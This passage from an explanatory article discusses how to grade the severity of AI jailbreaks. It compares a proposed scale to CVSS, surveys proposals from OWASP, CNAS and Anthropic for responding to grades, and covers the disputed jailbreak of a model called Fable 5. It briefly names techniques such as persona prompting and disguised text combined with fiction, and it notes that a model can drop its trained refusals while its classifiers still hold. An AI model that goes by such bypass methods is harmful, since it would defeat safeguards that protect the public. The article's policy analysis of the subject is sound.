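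Experience in software security suggests caution about relying on any of these scores. Anthropic cites as a precedent the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), research has found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone works no better than choosing at random. The score measures how bad a flaw could be, but doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected system does. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it.

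The same persona jailbreak could be a nuisance in a shop's customer-service chatbot and an emergency in an agent that can change the shop's servers. Only the business running the system knows which applies, so it has to assess the severity for its own system. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip this extra assessment, since most did with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

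Resilient Cyber favors moving the scale to an independent body and suggests OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers jailbreaks and other AI weaknesses and was at version 0.8 when the newsletter appeared. The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project. The founders also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US government agencies, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it. The Frontier Model Forum's draft is another candidate, and competing scales would bring back the inconsistency each is meant to fix.

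### Who acts on a grade

A severity grade only has an effect if someone has agreed how to respond to it. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing.

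CNAS wants the government to have a standing process of its own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models and grade its severity. They would then choose a response to match the grade, ranging from fixing the one jailbreak, through broader changes to the safeguards and identity checks on users, to cutting off public access. With Fable 5, the government's order led to public access being cut off before the two sides had agreed on how severe the jailbreak was.

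A CJS grade alone would probably not have settled that dispute. Anthropic and the officials would have disagreed about the capability gain, or about whether to raise the level because of what the bypass implied. The testing CNAS proposes would have helped more by letting officials check whether other models could do the same things. Such testing takes time, though, and the government acted within about a day of Amazon's call. A temporary, stricter classifier could limit the risk during testing with much less disruption than a shutdown.

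Warner wants Congress to set the rules for testing and approving advanced models. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. For now, much depends on informal pressure. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would need to go through the administration, and another person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

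### Claims that nobody can grade

A claim from an independent researcher also reportedly alarmed the government. Resilient Cyber points to Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker who claimed to have broken Fable 5 by combining disguised text with fiction. Fiction is close to persona prompting, though it's unclear from the brief description whether the model played a character. Anthropic rejected one public claim within days of the launch, arguing that the demonstration had not bypassed its safety classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026).

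Fable 5 has several layers of safeguards, so both sides in a dispute over a jailbreak's severity can be partly right. A model may abandon its trained refusals while the classifiers still block everything dangerous. A screenshot of a surprising answer can't show how much further the technique would go, so graders would need the prompt, repeated trials and a comparison with other tools.

A jailbreaker who announces a universal jailbreak but keeps the prompt secret creates an attention hazard and gives the developer nothing to fix. On the CJS scale, the technique could score 0 for discoverability if finding it took months of specialist work, or if graders considered the jailbreaker a trusted reporter. Graders would have no basis for the other three scores until the jailbreaker gave the prompt to the developer or an independent tester.
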